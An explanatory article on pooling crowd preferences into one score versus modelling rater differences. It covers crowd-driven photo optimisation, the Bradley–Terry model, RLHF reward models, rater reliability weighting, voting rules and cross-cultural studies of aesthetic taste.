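# Aggregating crowd preferences into one general preference versus modelling individual differences

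## What is a crowd's general preference, and how is it computed?

Preference aggregation is the combining of many people's judgements into one ranking, score or choice. Elections are a familiar example. Designers and AI developers do something similar with paid workers, who look at two images or two chatbot replies and pick the better one. A pooled preference, meaning one ranking or score for everybody, costs little to produce and averages out a good deal of random error. It also throws away the record of who wanted what. The other approach is to model the raters: estimate how their preferences differ, group by group or person by person, and keep those differences in the result. (A rater is anyone who supplies a judgement, whether the employer's word is worker, annotator or labeler.)

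It matters why two raters disagree. One of them may have made an error, such as misclicking or looking carelessly. Or they may want different things, in which case they would give the same two answers again tomorrow. Stable differences in what people want are called heterogeneity.

In *Computational Design with Crowds*, Koyama and Igarashi (2018) wanted software to find the best colour settings for a photograph. Their editor has six sliders, for brightness, contrast, saturation, and the balance of red, green and blue. Each slider runs from 0 to 1, so each version of the photograph corresponds to a list of six numbers, x = (x₁, …, x₆). They assume a "goodness function" g, which assigns each list a number for how pleasing the photograph looks. The software has to find the x at which g(x) is largest.

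Nobody can write g down, because it exists only in people's heads. Koyama and Igarashi argue that someone who sees a single design, without knowing the alternatives, will score it almost at random. The same person can readily pick the better of two designs, even without knowing how to improve either. Koyama and Igarashi also assume that g is smooth (moving a slider slightly changes the look only slightly) and stays the same over time, though it may have several peaks.

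Economists would call g a kind of utility, a number for how good an option is to a given person. Unlike an ordinary utility, g does not belong to any particular person.

### Two ways of asking the crowd

Koyama and Igarashi built two systems around this function. The first is designed to estimate g everywhere. It picks slider settings at random and shows workers the resulting photographs two at a time. In each pairwise comparison, workers judge which of the two would be better in a magazine or a product advertisement, using a five-point scale from "definitely the left one" to "definitely the right one", with a tie in the middle. Each task contains ten comparisons and pays 2 US cents. They posted 200 tasks for the photographs, which gave 2,000 comparisons for $4. They posted 600 tasks for a cartoon-like face with 53 adjustable parameters, where workers picked the more natural expression.

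The workers' answers contradict one another, so generally no set of scores satisfies them all. The system therefore chooses the scores that minimise the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the workers' comparisons and the other for differences in score between similar designs. Interpolation then fills in a value of g for every setting that nobody compared. Fitting a single set of scores hides disagreement among the workers. If half of them love a warm tint and the other half hate it, the warm and cool versions will tend to get similar scores, much as they would if nobody cared about tint.

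The software can use g to help a person edit. One interface generates 2,000 random settings and displays the nine with the highest estimated scores. Another colours each slider to show which values are good, and updates the colours as the user moves the other sliders.

The second system searches directly for the maximum. Each worker drags one slider to the point where the photograph looks best. The slider follows a straight line through the six-dimensional space, so moving it can change all six settings at once. In the first round, the line joins two random points. In later rounds, it joins the best design found so far to the design where a statistical model of the earlier answers predicts the largest expected improvement. This general technique, Bayesian optimisation, suits functions that are expensive to query, and here every query requires paid workers. In each round, the system posts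 seven copies of the task, waits for at least five answers, and takes the median slider position. It stops after 15 rounds, typically within a few hours. At 5 cents a task, the 7 × 15 tasks cost $5.25 per photograph.

Koyama and Igarashi asked crowd workers to choose among the original photograph, the crowd-made version, and the automatic corrections of Photoshop and Lightroom. The crowd-made version won in the cases they report, and they take this as evidence that the method can produce a "people's choice". They also ran the search three times from different starting points. The three photographs quickly grew more alike over the first four or five rounds and ended up similar.

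Both findings are consistent with a common taste, but they don't establish one. Suppose that 60% of workers like vivid colours and 40% like muted ones. About two in three batches of five answers will then have a vivid majority, which puts the median on the vivid side. Separate runs could still converge, and the vivid photograph could still get the most votes. Neither test would show that two in five workers dislike the result.

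The two systems carry different risks if that happens. In the first, the user's own goodness function determines the final design, even where it differs from the crowd's, and Koyama and Igarashi count this as an advantage. A poor estimate of g then wastes some of the user's time browsing. In the second, the crowd's answer may be the finished product.

Later work on the same problem moved away from the crowd. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) notes that a search with a single slider typically needs many rounds when the design has many parameters. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) replaces the slider's line with a plane, shown as a grid of clickable images. One user makes all the choices, so there are no preferences from different people to combine. In simulations with synthetic functions, this method found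 good designs in fewer rounds than the slider method.

### The assumption

Koyama and Igarashi are open about the premise of both systems. They assume that "a common 'general' preference exists that is shared among crowds", with perhaps small individual variation around it, and that many workers together will reveal it. In symbols, worker i judges design x by

g(x) + error,

where the error varies from one worker and one answer to the next, while g is the same for everybody. If enough workers answer, the errors largely cancel and something close to g remains.

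If each worker instead has a separate function gᵢ, the software can still compute the average of these functions, but we no longer have a reason to think that the average describes any one worker.

Koyama and Igarashi raise this worry themselves. Citing earlier research, they note that crowds from different backgrounds can have clearly different preferences in some design domains, and warn that a computation that ignores this gives a "less meaningful" answer. They list crowds whose tastes form several clusters as an open problem, and sketch an objective that would weight men's and women's preferences separately.

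Koyama and Igarashi also give the example of a website where people share colour palettes. The most popular palettes look quite different from one another but are about equally popular. Koyama and Igarashi treat them as several peaks of one goodness function, and suggest that software should offer a range of good designs instead of steering everyone towards a single peak. This interpretation may be right, but the same popularity counts would arise if each user liked only one style and the users split evenly among the styles. Most users would then be unhappy with whichever palette the software picked, whereas users who shared one goodness function would be happy with any of the top palettes.

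### From choices to numbers: the Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to utilities, one needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Give every option a utility u. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in utility. The probability is one half when the utilities are equal, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows, without reaching either.

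If three versions of a photograph have utilities of 1.5 (vivid), 0.5 (neutral) and 0 (muted), the model gives the vivid version a 73% chance of beating the neutral one, because its utility is 1 higher. The neutral version has a 62% chance of beating the muted one, with a difference of 0.5, and the vivid version has an 82% chance of beating the muted one, with a difference of 1.5. Adding 10 to all three utilities wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences. The utilities therefore have no natural zero, and a utility of 1.5 means nothing by itself.

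*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour and the choice of fonts. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it.

Hamilton and colleagues collect many derivations of the model, and two of them make its assumptions clear. One starts from the rule that the odds of A beating B, times the odds of B beating C, must equal the odds of A beating C. In the example, 2.72 × 1.65 ≈ 4.48, which are the odds that correspond to the 82%. If this rule holds for every three options, all the options can be placed on a single scale. A single scale cannot represent a crowd that tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

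The other derivation starts by requiring that the options' win totals contain all the information the data can provide about their strengths. Given which options were compared and how often, the fitted utilities then depend only on those totals, not on which rater chose which option. Ignoring who chose what is reasonable if the raters are interchangeable, but if they aren't, it discards the information needed to model their differences.

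When each person compares two photographs only once, their choices don't show whether they share a mild preference or have firm preferences that differ. Suppose 100 people compare a vivid and a neutral version, and 73 choose the vivid one. The model infers a utility gap of about 1 whether all 100 mildly prefer vivid colours, each with a 73% chance of choosing them, or 73 always choose vivid and 27 always choose neutral. To find out which is true, researchers would have to ask the same people again or look at how each person answered other questions.

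### The same assumption in AI training

Training a chatbot poses a problem much like that of the photograph. Developers can't write a formula for a good reply, but people can compare two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is a program that assigns each output a score, and it takes the place of g. Further training then pushes the AI system towards outputs with high scores.

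Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games before anyone applied it to chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to a short description of the task. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The reward function followed the Bradley–Terry model, except that Christiano and colleagues assumed raters answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for slips that happen however obvious the right answer is. If two contractors had different ideas of a good backflip, their disagreement would still be treated as error in a single shared preference.

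OpenAI's researchers applied the method to instruction-following language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, altered to output one number instead of text.

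Its training works through a penalty for each comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form:

penalty = −log P(chosen reply over rejected reply),

with P from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model already scores the chosen reply 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the rejected reply 1 point higher, the penalty is 1.31, and training shifts the scores to shrink it. When raters split evenly over a pair of replies, the average penalty is smallest if both replies get the same score. A reply that half the raters love and half detest thus ends up level with its rival, just like the warm tint in the photograph.

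The formula takes the prompt and the reply as inputs, but not the rater. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the usual methods assume that all raters share one preference, while real datasets mix anonymous people with very different tastes, values and expertise. Koyama and Igarashi made the same assumption, though AI developers seldom state it as openly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that people usually treat fitting a reward model as statistical estimation, in which hidden utilities are recovered from noisy comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, objects that when raters differ, the result is a single score that depends on which raters the developer sampled and how the training procedure weighs their answers, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

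Any two InstructGPT raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison were equally contentious, about 84 raters in 100 would have favoured the same reply, since two people drawn from such a group agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. Real comparisons surely vary, with some close to unanimous and others close to an even split. The training data could not show which were which, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. Its researchers wrote that where raters disagree, aligning a model to the average preference "may not be desirable".

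RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert credits it mainly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer method handles tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Differences between raters' preferences probably matter more as a result, because most of the questions left to human raters have no correct answer.

### A fact, a taste or a decision

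Lambert compares asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. A developer could send both questions to the same raters and score the answers with the same formula, but the scores would mean different things.

Koyama and Igarashi's slider system served more than one purpose. In one application, workers adjusted a computer-generated object to match one in a reference photograph as closely as possible. The aim was to find a fact, or something close to one, because some slider positions match the photograph better than others, and a worker who stops far from the match has made a mistake. When the system asked for the best-looking photograph, the aim was to find a shared taste. No outside standard exists for that, so the crowd can be right only about its own taste, and only if its members share one. A town council could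 also use the system to pick one photograph for its tourist poster. The residents may have no shared taste, but the council still needs a photograph, so it has to make a collective choice through a procedure that the losing side can accept.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, makes similar distinctions for AI training. Raters may provide evidence about a fact, provide evidence about what their community believes or prefers, or have the authority to decide as a "mini-legislature" that represents the public. Coyne adds a role with no counterpart in the poster example, in which raters extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. InstructGPT's raters had this role, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and looked for raters who agreed with them.

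The distinctions have practical consequences. Say that 60 of 100 raters call a reply offensive and 40 do not.

- If offensiveness is a fact, or a matter of company policy, the 40 are probably mistaken. The developer can record "offensive" and move on, and should hire raters who know the subject or the policy. High agreement among raters is a good sign.
- If the aim is to learn what the community thinks, the finding is the 60% itself, and rounding it up to "offensive" destroys it. The raters need no expertise, but they should be a representative sample. Low agreement among them is no defect, since it may be an accurate picture of the community. A shared taste is the special case in which the answers turn out to bunch together.
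- If the raters are there to decide, neither the verdict nor the percentage settles the matter. Someone has to justify a rule. Majority voting is the usual default, and Coyne notes that it is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can expect to win on others. A permanent minority has no such comfort, and the rule might then have to give its votes extra weight.

Developers often leave the aim unstated. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of harm, or the standards of the community. Raters will probably choose different standards and so answer different questions, and Coyne suggests that this may explain part of the low agreement that many RLHF projects report.

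## When does pooling raters recover a preference they share?

Suppose version A of a photograph is better than version B by a standard that all raters share, and each rater picks A with probability 0.6. If 25 raters answer independently, the majority picks A about 85% of the time. On average 15 of them choose A, and B wins only if 12 or fewer do. With 5 raters the figure is 68%, and with 101 it is 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows (recounted in Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013, *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*).

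Pooling works only if the raters' errors are independent. If the worse option has some feature that fools everybody on four questions in ten, and everybody is right on the other six, each rater is still right 60% of the time, but so is the majority, however many people vote. Something like this may happen with long chatbot replies. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four chatbots, and each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that people chose it. Part of that may be a sensible liking for detail, but to the extent that it is a bias, many people share it, so pooling does not remove it.

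Now suppose that taste is split instead, as with the vivid and muted photographs: 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A random sample of 25 still gives A a majority about 85% of the time, but the 85% is now the chance that the sample identifies the larger camp. More raters only measure the split more exactly: the standard error shrinks from about 10 percentage points with 25 raters to 1 point with 2,400. (A pooled score can still be useful, since under some conditions it ranks options by their average utility.)

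| | Shared preference, frequent errors | Stable split of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers for A | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that 25 raters give A a majority | 85% | 85% |
| Chance that two different raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that one rater gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

Only the last row tells the two crowds apart, and observing it takes a second answer from the same rater.

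Real crowds fall between the two columns. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i picks A, and let p be the average of these probabilities. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A random rater asked twice gives the same answer with a probability that is higher by twice the variance of pᵢ across raters. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others therefore measures how much raters differ, and it is zero when they are interchangeable. If 60% of people lean towards A, 40% lean towards B, and everyone picks against their own leaning one time in ten, raters agree with themselves 82% of the time and with one another 51% of the time.

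The rate at which raters agree with each other is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree with themselves. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they had also matched their own earlier answers 73% of the time when repeating comparisons, error alone would explain the disagreement, but if they had matched them 95% of the time, most of it would come from differences in their preferences.

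### Asking the same rater again

A rater who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it, so a good retest hides the earlier choice and leaves some time before asking again. Such tests are scarce in AI feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF ratings may not reflect genuine preferences, note that the more widely used datasets rarely have anyone rate the same output twice.

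The best direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One reply drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again and favoured the same reply in 51 (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called that reply "much better" (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). The researchers excluded slight preferences when training and testing their reward model.

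Leaving aside second answers of "about the same", people who pick their real favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If five such raters shared a preference, their majority vote would identify it 94% of the time. But each participant judged replies written around their own life, so the 68% can't be compared with agreement between raters. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

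Broad statements of preference look steadier. In 2023, the people in PRISM-X wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these sentences two years later, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. This was a lenient test because people only had to approve their old answer, and 47% chose to edit it, though mostly in small ways. The same people also gave four conversations scores out of 100, then ranked them in the same sitting. The conversation they scored highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. Their tastes had little time to change, so most of the mismatches are probably error or near-ties.

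There is some evidence that raters differ in steady ways, though it comes from judgements of similarity rather than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged on a five-point scale how alike two AI responses were. When they rated a pair again after a long gap, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Different raters agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.37 for overall similarity. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a one-point difference lowers alpha but still counts as consistent in the repeat test. Still, this is roughly the pattern one would expect if each rater applied a steady standard and the standards differed.

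### Identical replies in PRISM

PRISM-X drew its participants from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored the replies of 21 language models. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In 44 cases, one person happened to score identical replies to the same prompt, and the median difference between the scores was 1 point (the mean was 5.8). In 40 cases, different people scored the same reply to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. For example, one person gave 97, 93 and 97 to three copies of "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Scores for that greeting from eight people ranged from 21 to 100.

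This is weaker evidence of heterogeneity than it looks. The duplicates were nearly always responses to a single prompt, so the person could see them together and notice that they matched. The 1-point difference therefore measures how precisely people place a slider, and is little evidence of whether they would place it there next week. Some of the 35 points must also come from how people use the scale, since one person may give a 60 where another who approves just as much gives a 90.

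Ghafouri and colleagues searched the same dataset for people who had scored the same thing very differently. They narrowed the cases down in four steps:

- They began with 136 pairs of ratings in which one rater had scored replies to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart.
- Requiring identical prompts left 135 pairs.
- Requiring identical replies as well left 65.
- Requiring that the same model had written both replies left 44. (These are not the 44 cases that the PRISM team had found.)

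The gaps in the final 44 cases ran from 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the cases by reading them. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", or answers from people with no real view. The idea comes from 1960s survey research, where people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated replies. They classed another 14 as preferences the rater had made up on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it once as balanced and once as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

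The cases show that some people give very different scores to the same words. This could be due to error or taste, but the cases also suggest that a rater may have no preference at all. Averaging many such answers still produces a number that looks like a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't show how common inconsistency is, because they kept only gaps of 15 points or more, which excluded consistent raters. Their main text does report a rate of 20%, or 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 candidates. But 70 of the 135 pairs with identical prompts involved different replies, and a rater who gives 80 to one reply and 40 to another has simply preferred the first. In an appendix, they count 43,933 candidate pairs at the same similarity threshold and classify 55% as inconsistent, but they don't explain why the total is so much larger. Many of these pairs may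 be ordinary comparisons between replies, since PRISM raters scored up to four replies to every opening prompt.

The 44 cases also probably don't record changes over time, although the paper describes them as ratings from different occasions. In PRISM, the opening replies came from different models, and each later turn offered two replies from the model the rater had chosen, so identical replies from one model would usually have appeared together. Carelessness could explain many of the gaps between ratings. Several of the published examples pair a high score with exactly 50, the score a slider left in the middle would give.

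In the analysis of a second dataset, PluriHarms, the total number of repeated judgements is known, so the rate of inconsistency can be calculated. Raters scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In the 281 cases where a rater scored both prompts in a pair, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For two requests to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating was 80 under one wording and 65 under the other. Recruiting more raters would not remove this difference, because the wording shifts the average itself.

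Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating judgements doesn't reveal whether raters read a word such as "helpful" in different ways, the problem that Coyne saw in the InstructGPT instructions. Such raters can each answer consistently, so somebody has to ask them what they meant. Repeats are still a cheap start. In the paper's example, repeating 500 of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

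### Weighting raters by reliability

It makes sense to trust raters less if they err more often. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true category. Suppose a rater calls 90% of harmful replies harmful, but also 30% of harmless ones. A verdict of "harmful" from this rater multiplies the odds that the reply is harmful by 0.9/0.3 = 3. A verdict of "harmless" is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the reply is harmless by 0.7/0.1 = 7.

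The procedure can estimate each rater's table even when the true categories are unknown. It starts with rough guesses at the items' categories, such as the majority answer for each item, and uses them to estimate the tables. It then uses the tables to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the idea to pairwise comparisons with a method called Crowd-BT. They give each rater a number η between 0 and 1, the probability that the rater reports the true order of a pair. Otherwise the rater reports the reverse:

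P(rater reports A over B) = η × P(A over B) + (1 − η) × P(B over A),

where the probabilities on the right come from the Bradley–Terry model. At η = 1 this is the ordinary model. At η = 0.5 the rater reports either order half the time whatever the options are, so the answers carry no information and drop out. At η = 0 the answers are reliably backwards, and the method turns them round. For options with nearly equal scores, the pull of one answer is proportional to 2η − 1, which means that a rater with η = 0.75 counts half as much as a perfect one.

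Chen and colleagues call raters near 0.5 spammers, and raters near 0 malicious or poorly informed. These labels are fair when a true order exists. The researchers wanted to recover "gold-standard" rankings, for instance of texts by reading difficulty. Someone who consistently puts the harder text first has probably misread the instructions, so correcting their answers recovers useful information.

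The same arithmetic gives a misleading result when raters' tastes differ. Suppose ten raters each compare a warm and a cool version of ten photographs, and the difference in appeal is the same for every photograph. Eight raters like warm colours, two like cool ones, and each rater follows their own taste nine times out of ten. The eight cast 72 votes for warm and the two cast 2, for a total of 74 out of 100.

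Crowd-BT starts with η = 1 for every rater, which gives warm a 74% chance of winning. It then estimates η for each rater. The eight who like warm colours agree with this ranking often enough to keep η = 1. The two who like cool colours contradict it nine times in ten, so their best-fitting value is 0. In the next round the method reverses their answers, so their 18 votes for cool count for warm and their 2 votes for warm count for cool. Warm now has 90 votes out of 100, and the fitting stops because the values of η no longer change. The result suggests a strong shared preference for warm, even though one rater in five prefers cool.

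A rater whose taste is unusual in only some respects loses weight instead. If a rater agrees with the crowd about sharpness but disagrees about warmth, and sees equally many clear-cut comparisons of each kind, their η comes out near 0.5, the same as for someone clicking at random. Their votes on sharpness then count for almost nothing, as do their votes on warmth.

Repeated questions would expose the mistake. The two raters who like cool colours match their own earlier answers 82% of the time, exactly as often as the other eight do, while a random clicker manages 50%. Crowd-BT doesn't use self-agreement. It measures agreement with an estimated truth, which here is just what most of the raters like. (Models that give each rater a personal deviation from the shared utilities have somewhere else to put a steady disagreement.)

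A filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tried on PluriHarms may carry a related risk, although it looks at each rater separately. They measure how much a person's harm ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, relative to how much that person's ratings vary in general. The less variable half of raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average, from which they conclude that inconsistent raters bias the pool towards leniency. But prompts on one theme can differ a lot in severity. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 100 counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who rates mild requests lower than serious ones does not. Dropping the more variable raters could therefore remove careful or permissive people along with careless ones. The paper does not establish whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

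### Voting rules and answer keys

When raters rank several options, a designer also has to choose a rule for combining the rankings. Mao and colleagues tested the common rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers earned 10 cents for putting four items in order, either pictures of dots, from fewest to most, or sliding-tile puzzles, by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers knew the correct order and could make it harder to find by bringing the numbers of dots closer together or choosing puzzles further from their solution. They collected about 3,200 rankings for each task and applied each rule to random groups of ten voters.

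Plurality, which counts only first places, is the crudest of these rules. In computer simulations with standard models of error, it was the worst at finding the top item, and the Borda rule, which gives an item one point for every item ranked below it, was among the best. In the human data, however, Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes about the top item, and plurality was never the worst. Plurality did make clearly more mistakes in recovering the whole order, while Borda did about as well as a more elaborate statistical model. Real errors evidently don't follow the standard models. The puzzle workers weren't interchangeable, since most judged by eye, some used pencil and paper, and a few wrote programs to find the solutions.

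All these results are counts of mistakes, and mistakes can be counted only when the correct answer is known. Mao and colleagues say their setting contains no "preferences", only estimates of quality. Suppose instead that 100 residents rank three posters for their town. Forty rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Plurality picks A, with 40 first places. Borda picks B, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A. If the residents were ranking pictures by number of dots, somebody could count the dots and see which rule had erred, but there is no such check for posters. A is the favourite of the largest group and the last choice of the other 60 residents, while B is nobody's last choice. Ten thousand more rankings in the same proportions would not settle which of the two the town should print.

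## How far do raters from different backgrounds disagree?

The town and its posters are invented, but researchers have asked large and varied groups of people to rate real websites, colours, streets and chatbots. Differences between groups' scores don't always matter to someone who has to pick one option. Suppose young residents score one poster 8 out of 10 and another 3, while old residents score them 6 and 5. The young residents have a stronger preference, but both groups would choose the first poster. If the old residents' scores were 5 and 6 instead, they would prefer the second poster, and any single choice would go against one of the groups.

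### Colourful and crowded websites

For *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, Reinecke and Gajos (2014) collected about 2.4 million ratings of 430 websites from nearly 40,000 volunteers in 179 countries. The volunteers took part through LabintheWild, a website that showed them how their taste compared with other people's instead of paying them. Each volunteer saw 30 screenshots for half a second each, too briefly to read much, and rated their visual appeal from 1 to 9. They then rated the same 30 again in a new order.

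The second round checked the raters' consistency. Reinecke and Gajos dropped the 4.9% of score pairs that differed by more than 2 points. In the remaining pairs, the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 0.7. This figure makes the raters look somewhat more consistent than they were, since the worst mismatches are gone and only minutes separated the two rounds. After further exclusions, such as people whose years of residence in various countries didn't add up to their age, 771,083 pairs from 32,222 people remained.

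Software measured each screenshot's colourfulness, on a scale from 1 to 9, and complexity, on a scale from 1 to 10. Colourfulness depends on how saturated the colours are and how they are spread over the page. Complexity depends mainly on how many separate blocks of text and images the page contains. Appeal rises with each property up to a point and then falls. The table shows where appeal peaks for several groups.

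| Group | Preferred colourfulness | Preferred complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Men | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Women | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Aged 12–20 | 6.5 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Aged 31–40 | 5.6 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Aged over 50 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| No high-school education | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Doctorate | 5.0 | 4.0 |

(The group without a high-school education includes children, but less educated people liked colourful pages more even after Reinecke and Gajos allowed for age.)

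Countries differed more than any of these groups. To compare them, Reinecke and Gajos kept only people who had never lived abroad for six months or more and whose parents shared their nationality. This left 18,448 people in 43 countries. Preferred colourfulness was between 3.6 and 4.4 in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, 6.1 in the United States, 6.9 in Chile and Malaysia, and 7.6 in Macedonia. Preferred complexity ranged from 2.5 in Russia to 4.6–4.8 in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Chile. Neighbouring countries often had similar tastes. All the instructions were in English, however, and the participants were people who enjoy online tests, so the Macedonians in the sample, for example, may not be typical of their country.

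A group's average can mislead when someone belongs to several groups. On average, women like colourful pages more than men do, but women over 40 and highly educated women like about the same level of colour as the average man.

Two groups with different peaks may still choose the same page from a given pair. Reinecke and Gajos published average scores for some of the screenshots that divided people most, and these include both agreement and reversal:

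- Under-20s gave one pair of sites 7.2 and 3.0, and over-50s gave them 5.4 and 4.8. Both groups prefer the first site, the young by 4.2 points and the old by 0.6.
- Under-20s gave another pair 5.6 and 3.4, and over-50s gave them 4.1 and 4.6. Here the order reverses.
- Women gave a third pair 6.4 and 5.6, and men gave them 5.5 and 6.4. The order reverses again.

Men's and women's scores differ by less than a point on each site in the last pair, although these sites are among the most divisive of the 430. Both groups would rank either site well above another from the same collection, which women scored 3.8 and men 2.8. Men and women therefore probably rank two sites in opposite orders only when the sites have similar overall appeal.

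### What 7% and 47% measure

Reinecke and Gajos also fitted a statistical model to predict the scores. Its fixed factors are the site's colourfulness and complexity, the rater's age, gender, education and country, and combinations of these, such as the extra appeal of colour to women. Together they explain 7% of the variance in the scores. Adding the identity of each rater and site to the model raises the figure to 47%.

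Demographics alone explain less than 7% of the variance in scores, because the 7% also includes the effects of colour and complexity on all raters. Adding the demographic factors improved the model's fit by far more than chance would (p < .0001), but with hundreds of thousands of scores, even a tiny effect would produce a p-value that low. Explaining 7% of the variance reduces the typical prediction error by less than 4%. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error falls from 2 points to 1.93.

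Most of the other 40 percentage points come from the separate averages that the model gives each site and each rater, rather than from individual taste. A site's average reflects merits that people generally notice but the two measures miss, such as good photographs. A rater's average reflects how generously they score, and someone who scores every site 2 points higher than you do still ranks the sites in the same order.

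For pooling, the taste that matters is how much a person likes a particular site beyond what the site's appeal and the person's generosity would predict. The model has no term for this, so it falls into the remaining 53%, together with error. The repeated ratings give a rough idea of how much of that is error. If the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.7, the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 2, their variance is 4, and error makes up about 6% of it. Even if memory and the discarded pairs hid two-thirds of the real error, most of the 53% would still be steady taste. Groups may share some of this taste in ways that colourfulness and complexity don't capture. Men, for instance, seemed to like strong primary colours on a white or grey background.

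A group's average is therefore a poor description of its members. Reinecke and Gajos located most of the peaks very exactly, with standard errors of about 0.04 for men and 0.03 for women. Those figures express how well the researchers know where the group's peak lies, and they would be just as small if few men had a favourite level anywhere near 5.8. (Whether demographic information still helps to predict individuals is a separate question, which depends on what else a model knows about them.)

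### Shapes, colours and tunes in ten countries

In *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) used much simpler items than websites, which combine many features. They collected 401,403 judgements from 4,835 people in ten countries, all born in the country where they lived. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the pleasantness of items that a computer generated at random. These were rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, and pairs of notes played together (harmonies) or in succession (very short melodies).

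Lee and colleagues mapped the average liking for every possible item in each country, then measured how well the countries' maps correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two countries put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. One comparison used the particular items, such as this blue beside that green. The other used only the relation between an item's two parts, such as how far apart the hues are on the colour wheel.

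| | Agreement on particular items | Agreement on relations |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Curves | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Colour pairs | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Harmonies | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Melodies | 0.25 | 0.38 |

People in all ten countries liked squares, and no country showed a special liking for the golden ratio. They liked bluish colours and disliked dark sandy ones, but agreed much less on how different two neighbouring colours should be. For harmonies, countries largely agreed on which intervals between notes sound pleasant, such as the octave, but not on how high or low the notes themselves should be. Even where overall agreement was high, some preferences were reversed between countries. Japanese participants, for example, liked straight lines, which were the least popular lines in France.

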